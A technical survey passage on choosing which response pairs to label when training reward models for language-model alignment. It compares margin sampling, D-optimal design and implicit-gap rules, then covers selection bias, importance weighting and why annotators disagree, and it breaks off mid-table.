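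Shen and colleagues aim to estimate the reward model's weights precisely, and therefore the reward gaps between responses. They recommend choosing pairs with moderate gaps and varied features, which D-optimal design does automatically. They tested eight selection rules, using an existing reward model in place of human annotators. The prompts came from the same Anthropic dataset, and the responses came from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, which gave 22,500 candidate pairs, and collected between 125 and 1,000 labels. D-optimal design and a variant that takes earlier labels into account ranked responses best and varied least between runs. Small batches with frequent retraining worked better than large ones. Allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts helped every rule, especially entropy sampling.

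The two groups disagree about whether a clear pair needs more labels once its winner is known. Zhao and Jun would stop labelling the pair with an interval from 2 to 6. But for anyone who has to weigh a wrong dose of medicine against having to check the leaflet, the difference between 2 and 6 could determine which behaviour the policy learns.

Getting every sign right also takes many labels. Halving the gap between two responses roughly quadruples the labels needed to find its sign, so most of the labels go to pairs where choosing the wrong response would matter least. A team that only wants good best-of-N selection could stop well before settling the closest pairs.

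Both groups found that relying on the learned gap alone was a mistake. In a simulation by Zhao and Jun, 60 pairs were clear and 40 were nearly tied, and the near ties all differed along the same combination of features. Margin sampling used its labels on the near ties, which gave little information about the other features. As a result, it did far worse than every other method at establishing signs, the task for which borderline pairs seem best suited.

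Shen and colleagues scored their reward models by rank correlation and best-of-500 selection, which both depend only on the order of the rewards. They did not compare the learned reward gaps with the true ones, so their experiments do not test the reward scale. Their design should protect the scale, because a design that neglected it would have a smaller determinant.

### A policy has gaps of its own

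Other researchers study which already labeled pairs to keep for training. Some report that pairs with large gaps are best and others that pairs with small gaps are best, but they don't all mean the same thing by "gap".

Many of these studies use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on labelled pairs without a separate reward model. It relies on the exponential formula for the best KL-penalised policy. Solved for the reward, that formula gives

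r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a constant for the prompt

The first term on the right is the policy's implicit reward. It is positive for responses that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. An implicit gap is the difference between two responses' implicit rewards, and an explicit gap is the difference between their scores from an external reward model.

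The two kinds of gap agree only once a policy has fully learned what the reward model rewards. Before training, the policy and the reference are the same model, so the logarithm is zero for every response and so is every implicit gap, even between a good answer and gibberish. A small implicit gap may therefore mean that two responses are about equally good, or that the policy has not yet learned to tell them apart.

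Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, build their method on this difference. They rank pairs by

|explicit gap| − |implicit gap|

A high value means the reward model gives the two responses clearly different scores but the policy does not yet separate them. Near ties have low values, and so do clear pairs that the policy has already learned.

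The absolute values guard against mistakes by the reward model. In one example, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 above the right one, while the policy's implicit gap favoured the right answer by 5.5. With signed gaps the pair would score 11.7, nearly seven times the average, and rank among the most valuable in the dataset. With absolute values it scores 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. But the rule also skips pairs where the policy is confidently wrong and the reward model is right. Huang and colleagues trained two models, of 8 and 9 billion parameters, on the top 40% of pairs by various measures, and their measure gave the best results.

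### Keeping the large explicit gaps

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, trained a reward model on most of the Anthropic dataset, used it to score the same pairs, and kept those with the largest gaps. They trained a new reward model on the remaining pairs and a policy against it. GPT-4 then compared the policy's responses with the ones that people had preferred in the test data:

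| Policy model | Win rate, all pairs | Best random subset | Best large-gap subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

The best large-gap subsets contained 40–60% of the pairs. Each win rate is based on 512 comparisons, so its standard error is about two points. Choosing the best subset size after seeing the results also inflates the win rates for both large-gap and random subsets. Even so, the large-gap subsets' advantage of 6 to 9 points is too large to dismiss.

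Lin and colleagues' explanation is less convincing. If people prefer A with probability p, the ideal loss for the pair gives weight p to an A label and 1 − p to a B label. A dataset with one label per pair puts all the weight on one label. Lin and colleagues call the resulting error a bias and conclude that it is smaller when gaps are large and similar to one another.

But a single vote drawn with probability p gives an unbiased estimate of the ideal loss. Over repeated draws, its average is

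p · loss(A label) + (1 − p) · loss(B label)

which is the ideal loss itself. The calculation by Lin and colleagues finds a bias because it always gives the label to the response that most people prefer. That would suit a dataset of majority labels, but not one with a single annotator's vote on each pair.

The rest is random variation. The two possible losses differ by exactly the learned gap, so if that gap is correct, the variance is gap² · p(1 − p), the same expression as the information about scale. The variance is zero at a tie, where the loss is 0.69 whichever side wins. Even if the label always goes to the favourite, the squared error for one pair is (1 − p)² · gap², which is also zero at a tie and peaks at a gap of about 1.3. The published formula hides this because it multiplies the average of (1 − p)² by the average of gap², as if the two were unrelated. Neither version of the calculation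 justifies discarding near ties.

A change in reward scale could explain the better policies. The reward models picked the winner in test pairs about as often with the filter as without it, but the filtered models scored higher on what Lin and colleagues call calibrated accuracy, the average probability that the model gives to the response the annotator chose. Despite the name, overconfidence can raise this measure. If 70% of people prefer A, a model that predicts 70% scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% on average, while one that predicts 99% scores about 70%. The filtered models probably produced wider gaps between rewards. With β unchanged, wider gaps push the policy further from the reference, and a developer could get a similar effect by lowering β. An experiment that retuned β for each reward model would separate this effect from a real improvement in the data.

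The filter also removed pairs whose labels were weak evidence of which response was better. GPT-4 judged 512 of the training pairs twelve times each. Its choice matched the original label less than half the time in the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, compared with 83% in the fifth with the largest. Reward models trained only on the pairs with the smallest gaps did worse than chance. However, the benefit of filtering shrank when fewer than about half the pairs remained, which Lin and colleagues attributed to models learning too simple a preference from the remaining data.

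### Keeping the small implicit gaps

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the reverse. They used a policy already trained with DPO to compute the implicit reward gap for every labelled pair, then trained a different model on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps.

The argument for labelling close pairs is based on the size of the training update, which for one pair is proportional to the logistic function of minus the reward gap (the preferred response's reward minus the other's). The update shrinks towards zero as the gap grows, so clear pairs soon contribute little. But a large update is not always informative, since a mislabelled pair can produce a larger one than a correctly labelled tie.

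Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed gap, the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and select the tenth with the smallest values. These values are far below zero, where the policy strongly prefers the response that the annotator rejected. If the policy prefers the rejected response in 30% of pairs, the selected tenth contains only the strongest of those disagreements and few near ties. The method is closer to looking for confident mistakes, whether the policy's or the annotators', than to margin sampling.

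On RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, reward models trained on the selected tenth of each dataset beat those trained on a random tenth by 1.3 to 4.0 points on all four datasets. They beat models trained on the full dataset on only one of the four, by half a point. On the Skywork dataset, the selected tenth gave 61% accuracy on reasoning questions, compared with 63% for a random tenth and 84% for the full dataset. Policies trained with DPO on the selected tenth did about one point better than those trained on a random tenth.

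So Lin and colleagues and Qi and colleagues could both be right, because a pair can have a large explicit gap and a small implicit one. Huang and colleagues deliberately look for such pairs. Label noise may also matter. Three of the four datasets that Qi and colleagues used had synthetic preferences, and a policy's disagreement with a consistent automatic scorer is more likely to reveal something the policy has yet to learn than its disagreement with noisy human labels. Label noise can't be the full explanation, because the selected tenth also beat a random tenth on the dataset with human preferences. Filters that need the label save computing time but not annotators' time, so these results are little help in choosing which pairs to send to people.

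### A rule that later papers reversed

Among the best-known studies of implicit gaps, only *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) chose pairs before anyone had labelled them. Later papers describe its rule in opposite ways. *CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for combining human and AI labels, describes the rule as picking the smallest implicit gaps. Shen and colleagues credit Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues with both the largest-gap rule and entropy sampling.

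Muldrew and colleagues write that they "prioritize prompt/completion pairs with higher differences", meaning the largest implicit gaps, to find pairs on which the policy is confidently wrong. They also use entropy, but to measure how varied the policy's responses to a prompt are, whereas entropy sampling measures how uncertain the winner of a comparison is. Their combined method first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, then picks the pairs with the largest gaps.

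They tested the rule on two models of about 800 million parameters, with GPT-4 in place of human annotators and nine runs of each method. On film reviews, the largest-gap rule raised the win rate over the original model from 76% to 82% after 256 labels, but only from 88% to 90% after 768. On summaries of Reddit posts, its win rate against human-written summaries was 60% after 512 labels, compared with 56% for random selection. The methods were indistinguishable in the first round of 128 labels. This was inevitable for the largest-gap rule, because the policy was still identical to the reference and all the implicit gaps were zero.

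The reversed rule also did better than random selection in at least one test. On school mathematics problems, after four rounds of 300 labels each, Xu and colleagues report 37.3% accuracy with the reversed rule and 34.6% with random selection. If their code follows their description, choosing pairs with small implicit gaps and choosing pairs with large ones have each beaten random selection by a few points in different settings, which is weak support for either approach.

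*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the combined method of Muldrew and colleagues on newer models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using several reward models and GPT-5 models as judges. The method did not consistently improve win rate over random selection, and each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took 20.2 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models already have most of the knowledge they need, so almost any sample of their own responses makes good training data.

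Gemma-2B, the model most prone to collapse, was the exception. When it was trained for harmlessness with random pairs, its average score on general-ability benchmarks fell by 9.6 points under one judge and 12.4 under another. The standard deviations were about 15 because only some runs failed badly. With active selection, the average changed by less than half a point.

Oh and colleagues' active method picks the pairs with the largest implicit gaps, so their study didn't test margin sampling. They call the method "uncertainty-based", which makes the result sound like evidence against labelling borderline pairs. They also didn't train a reward model on the selected pairs, and they measured success by win rates and benchmark scores, not by the accuracy of any gap.

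### What Meta did for Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta's published accounts of its Llama models show that large projects have managed without any of these rules. For Llama 2, in 2023, annotators wrote a prompt and compared two responses. The responses came from different versions of the model and were generated with different amounts of randomness so that they would vary. Meta collected more than a million comparisons in weekly batches, using newer models as they became available. As the models improved, annotators rated a growing share of pairs as nearly equal, so the data moved towards the decision boundary even though nobody had selected pairs for that purpose.

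In 2024, Meta again drew the two responses from different models for Llama 3 and asked annotators how much better the preferred one was. It trained both the reward model and the policy only on pairs where the annotator rated the chosen response "better" or "significantly better", and discarded pairs with similar responses. This is the opposite of concentrating on borderline pairs, and it saved no labelling because annotators had already judged the discarded pairs. Selection also depended on the annotator's answer rather than a model's prediction, so a pair on which people split 60 to 40 would stay in the data only if the one person who saw it happened to have a strong preference.

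## Whether choosing borderline pairs biases the fitted model

Suppose a team labels mostly borderline pairs but takes the same care over every label. This does not bias the learned score gaps in the long run if the Bradley–Terry formula describes how annotators choose and the reward model can represent the true scores, though the gaps are less certain where the team collected few labels. If either condition fails, the choice of pairs changes which scores the reward model converges to, and collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't correct this.

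### Choosing by content

Suppose a pool contains near ties and clear pairs. The near ties have a true gap of 0.2, so 55% of people prefer the better response. The clear pairs have a true gap of 2.2, so 90% do. A team with 10,000 labels could split them evenly between the two groups or use 9,900 on the near ties. Either way, about 90% of the votes on clear pairs will go to the better response, so the log loss for those pairs is still lowest at a gap of 2.2.

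Having fewer labels does make the estimate less precise. The standard error of the larger gap is 0.05 with 5,000 labels and 0.33 with 100. With only 100 labels, the estimate is also about 0.04 too high on average, but this error disappears as the number of labels grows.

Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2019) state the condition behind this result in *The Label Complexity of Active Learning from Observational Data*: given an example's content, its label must be independent of whether the learner sees it. Margin sampling meets this condition even though it uses earlier labels to choose the next pair, because those labels don't affect how the next annotator votes on that pair.

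### Choosing by the label

Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, which is a true gap of 0.85. A team keeps only the votes of annotators who rated their choice clearly better, as Meta did for Llama 3. If 60% of A's supporters feel that strongly but only 20% of B's do, the team keeps 42 votes for A and 6 for B out of every hundred. A's share rises to 87.5% and the learned gap to 1.95. In general,

learned gap = true gap + log(share of A votes kept / share of B votes kept)

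The added term is zero only if the team keeps votes for A and B at the same rate, and collecting more labels doesn't shrink it. The filter that Qi and colleagues tested can do more damage. Where the policy firmly favours A, the filter keeps votes for B and drops votes for A, so the reward model learns that B always wins.

Some developers skip the vote and simply take the winners from a strong language model and the losers from a weak one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that if the two are sampled independently for each prompt, a Bradley–Terry model fits exactly, with the score

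r(x, y) = log(chance that the strong model writes y / chance that the weak model writes y)

Replacing the weak model therefore changes the scores the reward model is trained toward, as well as the precision of those scores. If developers make the winning response by editing the losing one, the two are no longer independent, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model may then not fit at all.

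### What narrow coverage costs

Pukdee and colleagues prove that, when their assumptions hold, training recovers the true preference probabilities for pairs that appear in the data. Their proof does not cover pairs that nobody compared.

Comparisons between near ties can still be used to estimate a large gap, because gaps add up. If sixteen responses to one prompt are each 0.2 better than the next, the best beats the worst by 3. A team that compares only neighbours can estimate that gap by adding up the fifteen small ones. The standard error of the estimate is 0.30 if 10,000 labels are spread evenly over the neighbouring pairs, and 0.05 if they all compare the best response with the worst. Comparing neighbours takes about 41 times as many labels to reach the same precision.

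Pukdee and colleagues measure how well a set of comparisons ties responses together, and call the measure connectivity. It considers every pair of reward models of a given type and finds the smallest value of

(average squared difference between their gaps on the training pairs) / (variance of the difference between their scores on test responses)

When connectivity is low, two reward models can agree on almost every pair annotators compared and still differ greatly on other pairs. The bound on the average squared error of the learned gaps is proportional to 1/connectivity. If each of the sixteen responses has its own score, comparing only neighbours gives about a fiftieth of the connectivity that comparing all 120 pairs equally often would give.

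In a simulation with sixteen items and true scores between −1 and 1, Pukdee and colleagues sampled losing responses with probability proportional to exp(α · score). A positive α favors high-scoring losers, which they call "hard negatives", and a negative α favors low-scoring ones, which they call "easy negatives". Connectivity was 3.3 at α = 0 and 4.0 at α = −0.5, but only 0.03 at α = −16 and 0.006 at α = 16. When connectivity was low, the model was reliably poor at ranking responses, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

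The damage at both extremes of α comes from comparing responses within a narrow band of quality, so the result for easy negatives isn't a warning against clear pairs. To keep the true scores fixed, the simulation had to sample winners with probability proportional to exp((α + 1) · score), so the winners shifted along with the losers. At α = −16 both responses usually come from the bottom of the range, and at α = 16 both come from the top. A team that labels near ties at every level of quality avoids much of this problem, though it still has to estimate large gaps by adding up many small ones.

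Pukdee and colleagues also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, adjusting only a final layer on top of a frozen language model. They tested all four on pairs from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset, using another reward model to supply the correct answers.

| Training data | Average learned gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
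| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP (Reddit votes) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two safety-related datasets have the lowest connectivity and the lowest accuracy, as the theory predicts. But this is weak evidence, because the four datasets also differ in prompts and label quality, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of being tested on data like its own. The connectivity figures are also doubtful. By definition, connectivity is 1 when training and test pairs come from the same distribution, yet UltraFeedback scored 0.0009 on its own test pairs, lower than SHP. The measure depends on the worst-covered combination of several thousand features, which is probably hard to estimate from 10,000 pairs.

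### When no Bradley–Terry model fits

All of this assumed that some reward model could match every preference probability. Without that assumption, Pukdee and colleagues show that the expected log loss is, up to constants, the average over the labelled pairs of

p · log(p / q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

where p is the share of annotators who prefer A and q is the reward model's prediction. This is the KL divergence between two probabilities for a single pair. It is zero when they match and grows as they move apart. Training therefore finds the closest Bradley–Terry model, with each pair counting in proportion to how often it appears in the data.

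If one set of scores makes every term zero, the proportions of pairs don't affect the best fit, which is why selection by content was harmless before. If no such set exists, fitting the reward model trades errors on some pairs against errors on others, with more weight on the pairs that annotators saw most often. Changing which pairs to label then changes the best fit.

Pukdee and colleagues tested part of this in a simulation by adding circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A). No set of scores can represent such preferences, but the researchers balanced them so that the closest Bradley–Terry model stayed the same. As the data grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores approached that same target with and without the circular preferences. The average error in predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points without them, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 with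 them. The experiment did not vary the mix of pairs, so the claim that selection changes the target depends on the theorem.

### An example with careless votes

Suppose annotators follow the Bradley–Terry formula 90% of the time and choose at random otherwise, a lapse rate of 10%. Half the random votes go to each response, so

share choosing the better response = 0.05 + 0.9 × logistic(true gap)

Any one of these vote shares can be matched by some learned gap, but the gaps between neighbouring responses don't sum to the gap between the best and the worst. The votes imply a gap of 0.18 between neighbours among the sixteen responses, so the fifteen gaps sum to 2.70. Direct votes on the best against the worst imply a gap of only 2.28, while the true gap is 3.

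A reward model fitted to the neighbours alone learns 0.9 of every true gap. It predicts that 93.7% of annotators will choose the best response over the worst, when 90.7% actually do. Fitting the direct comparisons gives the right 90.7% but shrinks the gap to about 2.3. A mixture of the two falls in between:

| Share of labels on best against worst | Learned gap between them (true gap 3) | Predicted share choosing the best |
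|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.70 | 93.7% |
| 1% | 2.53 | 92.6% |
| 10% | 2.33 | 91.1% |
| 50% | 2.29 | 90.8% |

The direct comparisons have a large effect on the fit because stretching the whole scale changes the gap in a direct comparison fifteen times as much as the gap between neighbours. Making one label in ten a direct comparison is enough to move the fit most of the way.

Which of these fits is distorted depends on what the team wants from the scores. If the random votes are mistakes, the target is the gap of 3, and the reward model trained on near ties comes closer to it. Its error is also uniform, so tuning β will absorb it. The direct labels shrink large gaps more than small ones. If a good answer beats gibberish by 6, and the data contain no answers of intermediate quality, the votes imply a gap of 2.90, and no such gap can exceed 2.94. Compression like this can make a policy take bad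 risks. Here, choosing pairs near the decision boundary preserves the relative sizes of the gaps but makes the estimates much less precise.

If the team wants to predict labels, the reward model trained on near ties is the distorted one, and it will be overconfident on held-out votes for clear pairs.

The votes alone may not settle which view is right, because with one vote per annotator they can't distinguish carelessness from indifference. Suppose nobody is careless, but one person in ten is indifferent between the responses and picks either at random. The formula is the same, but the random votes now reflect people's actual preferences. Averaged over everyone, the gap between best and worst is 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, which the near ties recover, while a gap of 2.28 gives the share of people who would choose the best response over the worst.

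Clear pairs can also stretch the scale. If choices follow Thurstone's normal curve instead of the logistic one, with the same slope at zero, 97.0% of people choose the better response at a gap of 3. In a Bradley–Terry model, that percentage corresponds to a gap of about 3.5, so adding clear pairs would stretch the large gap. The direction of the error depends on how the true curve differs from the logistic one, and near ties provide little evidence of this because the normal and logistic curves are almost identical there.

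### When an AI judge supplies the labels

An AI judge that agrees with people on average can still bias a reward model when an algorithm picks the pairs. Suppose a judge overstates people's preference for long answers by 10 percentage points on technical questions and understates it by 10 points on casual ones. The errors cancel if the labelled pairs are split evenly between the two types. If the selection rule makes 80% of the pairs technical, the judge overstates the preference by 6 points on average.

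*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the general formula for this effect. It also compares selection rules on an archive of 49,635 Chatbot Arena comparisons with labels from 17 AI judges. The main measure is regret, the loss from using the resulting policy instead of one based on human preferences. Average regret was 0.0089 before any new labels. Random selection lowered it to 0.0049 and D-optimal design to 0.0025, but entropy sampling raised it to 0.0134.

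D-optimal design halved the regret of random selection, so this doesn't show that selection itself does harm. It also doesn't show how much of the damage came from the judges' biases. Imprecision was clearly a large part of the problem, because every rule fed the same estimator, which already allowed for judge bias, and adding a few human labels without any judge labels raised regret to 18.3. The effect on predicting human choices was small, with every method's accuracy between 56.8% and 58.3%.

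Du and colleagues propose a rule that adds a term for the judge's bias to the gap and uses some trusted human labels to estimate that term together with the reward. The rule favours pairs that help to separate bias from reward, and it reached a regret of 2.0. In their simulations, however, its advantage reversed when there was little past data for learning the form of the bias.

### Weights that undo the selection

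A standard remedy for uneven selection is to give more weight in training to the kinds of example that the selection rule rarely picks. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, worked out how to do this when a learner picks examples one at a time from a fixed pool, without repeats.

They start by noting that the average loss on actively chosen examples is a biased estimate of the average loss on the pool. In a pool where half the pairs have a gap of 0.2 and half a gap of 3, the expected log loss is 0.69 on the near ties and 0.19 on the clear pairs, even with perfect scores. The pool average is therefore 0.44, but a team that labels only near ties will measure 0.69.

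A biased estimate of the loss doesn't always bias the fitted model. If the reward model can represent the true scores, those scores minimise the expected loss on every pair, and therefore any weighted average of those losses. Correcting the weights can change the long-run result only when the model has to accept larger errors on some pairs to reduce errors on others.

To apply the correction, a team does the following:

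1. Turn the selection rule into probabilities, so that every unlabelled pair in the pool has some chance of coming next.
2. Record the probability q of each chosen pair at the moment of choosing it.
3. After collecting M labels from a pool of N pairs, give the m-th chosen pair the weight

   v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) · q) − 1)

4. Multiply each pair's loss by its weight and train on the average.

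Under random selection, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. With 100 labels from a pool of 1,000, the first pair selected gets a weight of 0.28 if it was five times as likely to be chosen as under random selection, and 9.1 if it was a tenth as likely. The weights average 1, and the weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss over the whole pool for any fixed reward model.

Ordinary margin sampling gives every pair except its top choice zero probability of selection, and no weight can make up for pairs that never appear. Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing a pair at random with a small probability ε and following the rule otherwise, or using a softmax, which gives pairs with better selection scores a higher probability without excluding the rest.

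The weighting increases variance. With ε = 0.1, about ten of the 100 labels go to random pairs. Those ten get weights between 9 and 10, while the pairs that margin sampling picked get weights of 0.1 or less. The random pairs therefore carry about 95% of the total weight, and the 90 borderline labels the team paid for have little effect on the fit. Together, the 100 labels are worth roughly as much as eleven equally weighted ones.

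Weighting doesn't always increase variance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that choosing examples in proportion to their loss would give the pool's loss exactly, and they found lower variance in practice with a good selection rule. But the loss on a preference pair depends on a vote that hasn't happened yet, so the best a team could do is choose pairs in proportion to their expected root-mean-square loss. This is 0.70 at a gap of 0.2, 0.67 at a gap of 3 and 0.30 at a gap of 6. To estimate the loss, a team would therefore choose near ties only slightly more often than fairly clear pairs.

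Yan and colleagues limit the variance in two ways. They discard examples whose weight exceeds a threshold, which they raise as the data grow. This introduces some bias but makes the estimates more stable. They also pool data from different rounds. Suppose a clear pair had a 10% chance of selection in one round and a 0.1% chance in another round of the same size. Weighting each round separately would give the pair a weight of 10 or 1,000, depending on the round. Pooling the rounds gives it the average chance, 5.05%, and a weight of about 20.

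Even perfect weights can only move the fit towards what labels for the whole pool would give. In the example with careless votes, if the pool contains many direct comparisons of best and worst, weighting would move the learned gap from 2.70 towards 2.28. The reward model would then predict votes better but recover the preferences behind them less well.

### Whether the weights help in practice

Farquhar and colleagues found that the weights improved a linear regression that fitted a straight line to curved data. Training without the weights pulled the line towards the unusual points that active learning had picked, while training with them gave nearly the same line as labelling the whole pool would have.

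For neural networks, the weights removed the bias in the estimated loss but didn't improve the trained model. The main test used an image classifier with about 80,000 parameters on handwritten digits, with noisy labels and some digits much more common than others. Weighted training slightly worsened the classifier's test loss and hurt its accuracy a little more. In variations with clothing images, balanced classes and a different kind of network, weighted training did about as well as unweighted training or slightly worse.

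Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A large network trained on few examples fits them too well, so its training loss is too low. Active learning picks hard examples, which raises the measured loss. On the digits, the two errors were about the same size and partly cancelled, so the selection bias acted as a crude form of regularisation. On the clothing images, the error from overfitting was much larger, and removing the selection bias made little difference.

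The argument applies to reward models only by analogy. A reward model that trains one layer on top of a frozen network resembles the linear regression, so weighting the pairs has a better chance of helping there. One that adjusts billions of parameters on a few thousand labels resembles the image classifier. But even a large model can't fit every set of labels, because careless votes imply inconsistent score gaps between responses, and the model can give each response only one score.

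As of December 2026, no one seems to have published tests of these weights on reward models trained on actively chosen preference pairs. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*. They simulated users who sometimes copy a response they like, then trained reward models on the copied and uncopied responses. Weighting by the inverse of the estimated chance of feedback cut the share of variance the reward model explained from 12% to 6% on one dataset, left it at about 15% on another and raised it from 55% to 59% on the third. Their problem was harder than correcting margin sampling, because the chance of feedback depended on whether the user liked the response, and the method counted every uncopied response as bad.

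*Patterning in Practice* (2026) retrained a reward model with a separate weight for each preference pair, so weighting is feasible at that scale. But the paper chose the weights to stop the model from relying on surface cues, not to correct for how the pairs had been selected.

Teams have a stronger reason to use weights when they only want to evaluate a finished model, because there is no overfitting for the selection bias to cancel. Farquhar and colleagues recommend weights for this purpose, and *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) and *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) use them to estimate a model's average loss from a few labels.

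## What annotators' agreement says about borderline pairs

Before a team gives borderline pairs extra time or assigns them to experts, it should find out why annotators disagree about them. A vote near 50% can have three causes, and more careful labelling helps with only one.

### Three causes of a split vote

Everyone may find the two responses equally good. If two answers about a wine stain are nearly identical, for example, each annotator might as well choose at random, and the reward model should give both answers the same score.

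People may instead hold firm but opposite preferences. If half of them want a one-line answer and half want a full explanation, the vote again splits 50-50, although nobody is indifferent. A reward gap of zero predicts the vote correctly, but collecting more votes will only confirm the split.

Careless labeling can also make a clearly better response look only slightly better. If 80% of annotators miss a subtle error in one of two long proofs and guess, while the rest choose the valid proof, the valid proof gets only 60% of the votes, and more careful checking would raise that share.

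The vote share can't separate these causes, but other evidence can:

| Cause | Same person asked again | Stated strength | Effect of more care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quality | Switches about half the time | Tie or slight preference | Still split |
| Opposed preferences | Repeats the choice | Strong, on both sides | Still split |
| Careless labels | Often switches | Unreliable | Vote moves towards the better response |

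The Bradley–Terry formula is the same whether annotators' personal biases are permanent or change each time they look at a pair. In *TASTE*, a dataset of designers' preferences between AI-generated images, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) similarly write that the same level of disagreement can reflect random ratings, a weak shared preference or groups with incompatible tastes.

### How little four votes reveal

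Most preference datasets have one vote per pair, and four is generous. If annotators vote independently, four votes fall as follows:

| True share preferring A | Unanimous | Three to one | Two to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 50.0% | 37.5% |
| 60% | 15.5% | 49.9% | 34.6% |
| 75% | 32.0% | 46.9% | 21.1% |
| 90% | 65.6% | 29.5% | 4.9% |

With four votes per pair, about one in eight true 50–50 pairs gets a unanimous vote, and a 50–50 pair can barely be distinguished from a 60–40 one. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset are true 50–50 splits and half are 90–10. Then 16% of the unanimous pairs are really 50–50, and so are 63% of the pairs with a three-to-one vote, so treating three to one as a clear majority would be wrong more often than right.

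### Why people disagreed in two public datasets

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the individual votes behind two datasets whose creators had previously published only combined labels. Four annotators judged each of MultiPref's roughly 10,000 pairs, choosing a response or a tie and marking any preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference between the two responses' scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

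"Diverging Preferences: When Do Annotators Disagree and Do Models Know?" defines preferences as diverging when annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every vote was a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. The exception excludes many pairs whose responses are equally good, so opposed preferences and careless labels should be more common among the remaining pairs.

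These percentages can include pairs on which opinion was far from evenly divided. A pair counts even if it has only one significant vote for A and one slight vote for B, and when 90% of people prefer A, at least one of four annotators will disagree 34% of the time. In the test data, at least one annotator significantly preferred A and at least one other significantly preferred B on 74 of 500 MultiPref pairs (15%) and 69 of 576 HelpSteer2 pairs (12%).

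Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the diverging pairs and recorded what people seemed to disagree about. A pair could have several causes.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
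| The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste, not annotators' mistakes. Their table only partly supports this, because it has no row for careless votes. Two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so a reader can find a reason for a vote even when the annotator clicked at random. The last row is also ambiguous, since one annotator may have missed a factual error that another noticed. The table does show that annotators usually had something to disagree about, which makes pure indifference an unlikely explanation for most of these pairs.

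### Reward models on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on each dataset, once with only the majority label for each pair and once with every annotator's vote as a separate example. They measured the average probability each model gave to the response it favoured, where 50% would be a tie.

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
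|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Diverging | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

The models scored the two responses about as far apart when annotators were divided as when they agreed. Training on all the votes narrowed these gaps overall, but they remained similar for divided and agreed pairs. Models trained on HelpSteer2's 1–5 scores to predict a score directly followed the same pattern. With majority labels, their scores for the two responses differed by 0.81 points on agreed pairs and by 0.83 on the most strongly divided ones.

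Small samples of annotators explain some of this, because a few of the "agreed" pairs must really be 75–25 splits. But the models did give noticeably smaller gaps to pairs that most annotators called ties. They had learned to recognise equal quality but not opposed preferences. If other reward models behave similarly, margin sampling will mostly select pairs of equal quality, where labels are least useful, and miss many of the pairs that annotators disagree about.

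As an alternative, Zhang and colleagues trained a model that gives each response a mean and a variance instead of a single score. The difference between two responses then has a normal distribution. Values between −0.5 and 0.5 correspond to a tie, values up to 1.5 either way to a slight preference, and anything beyond that to a significant one. Two pairs with the same mean difference of zero can then look quite different:

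| Standard deviation of the difference | Tie | Slight preference, each way | Significant preference, each way |
|---|---|---|---|
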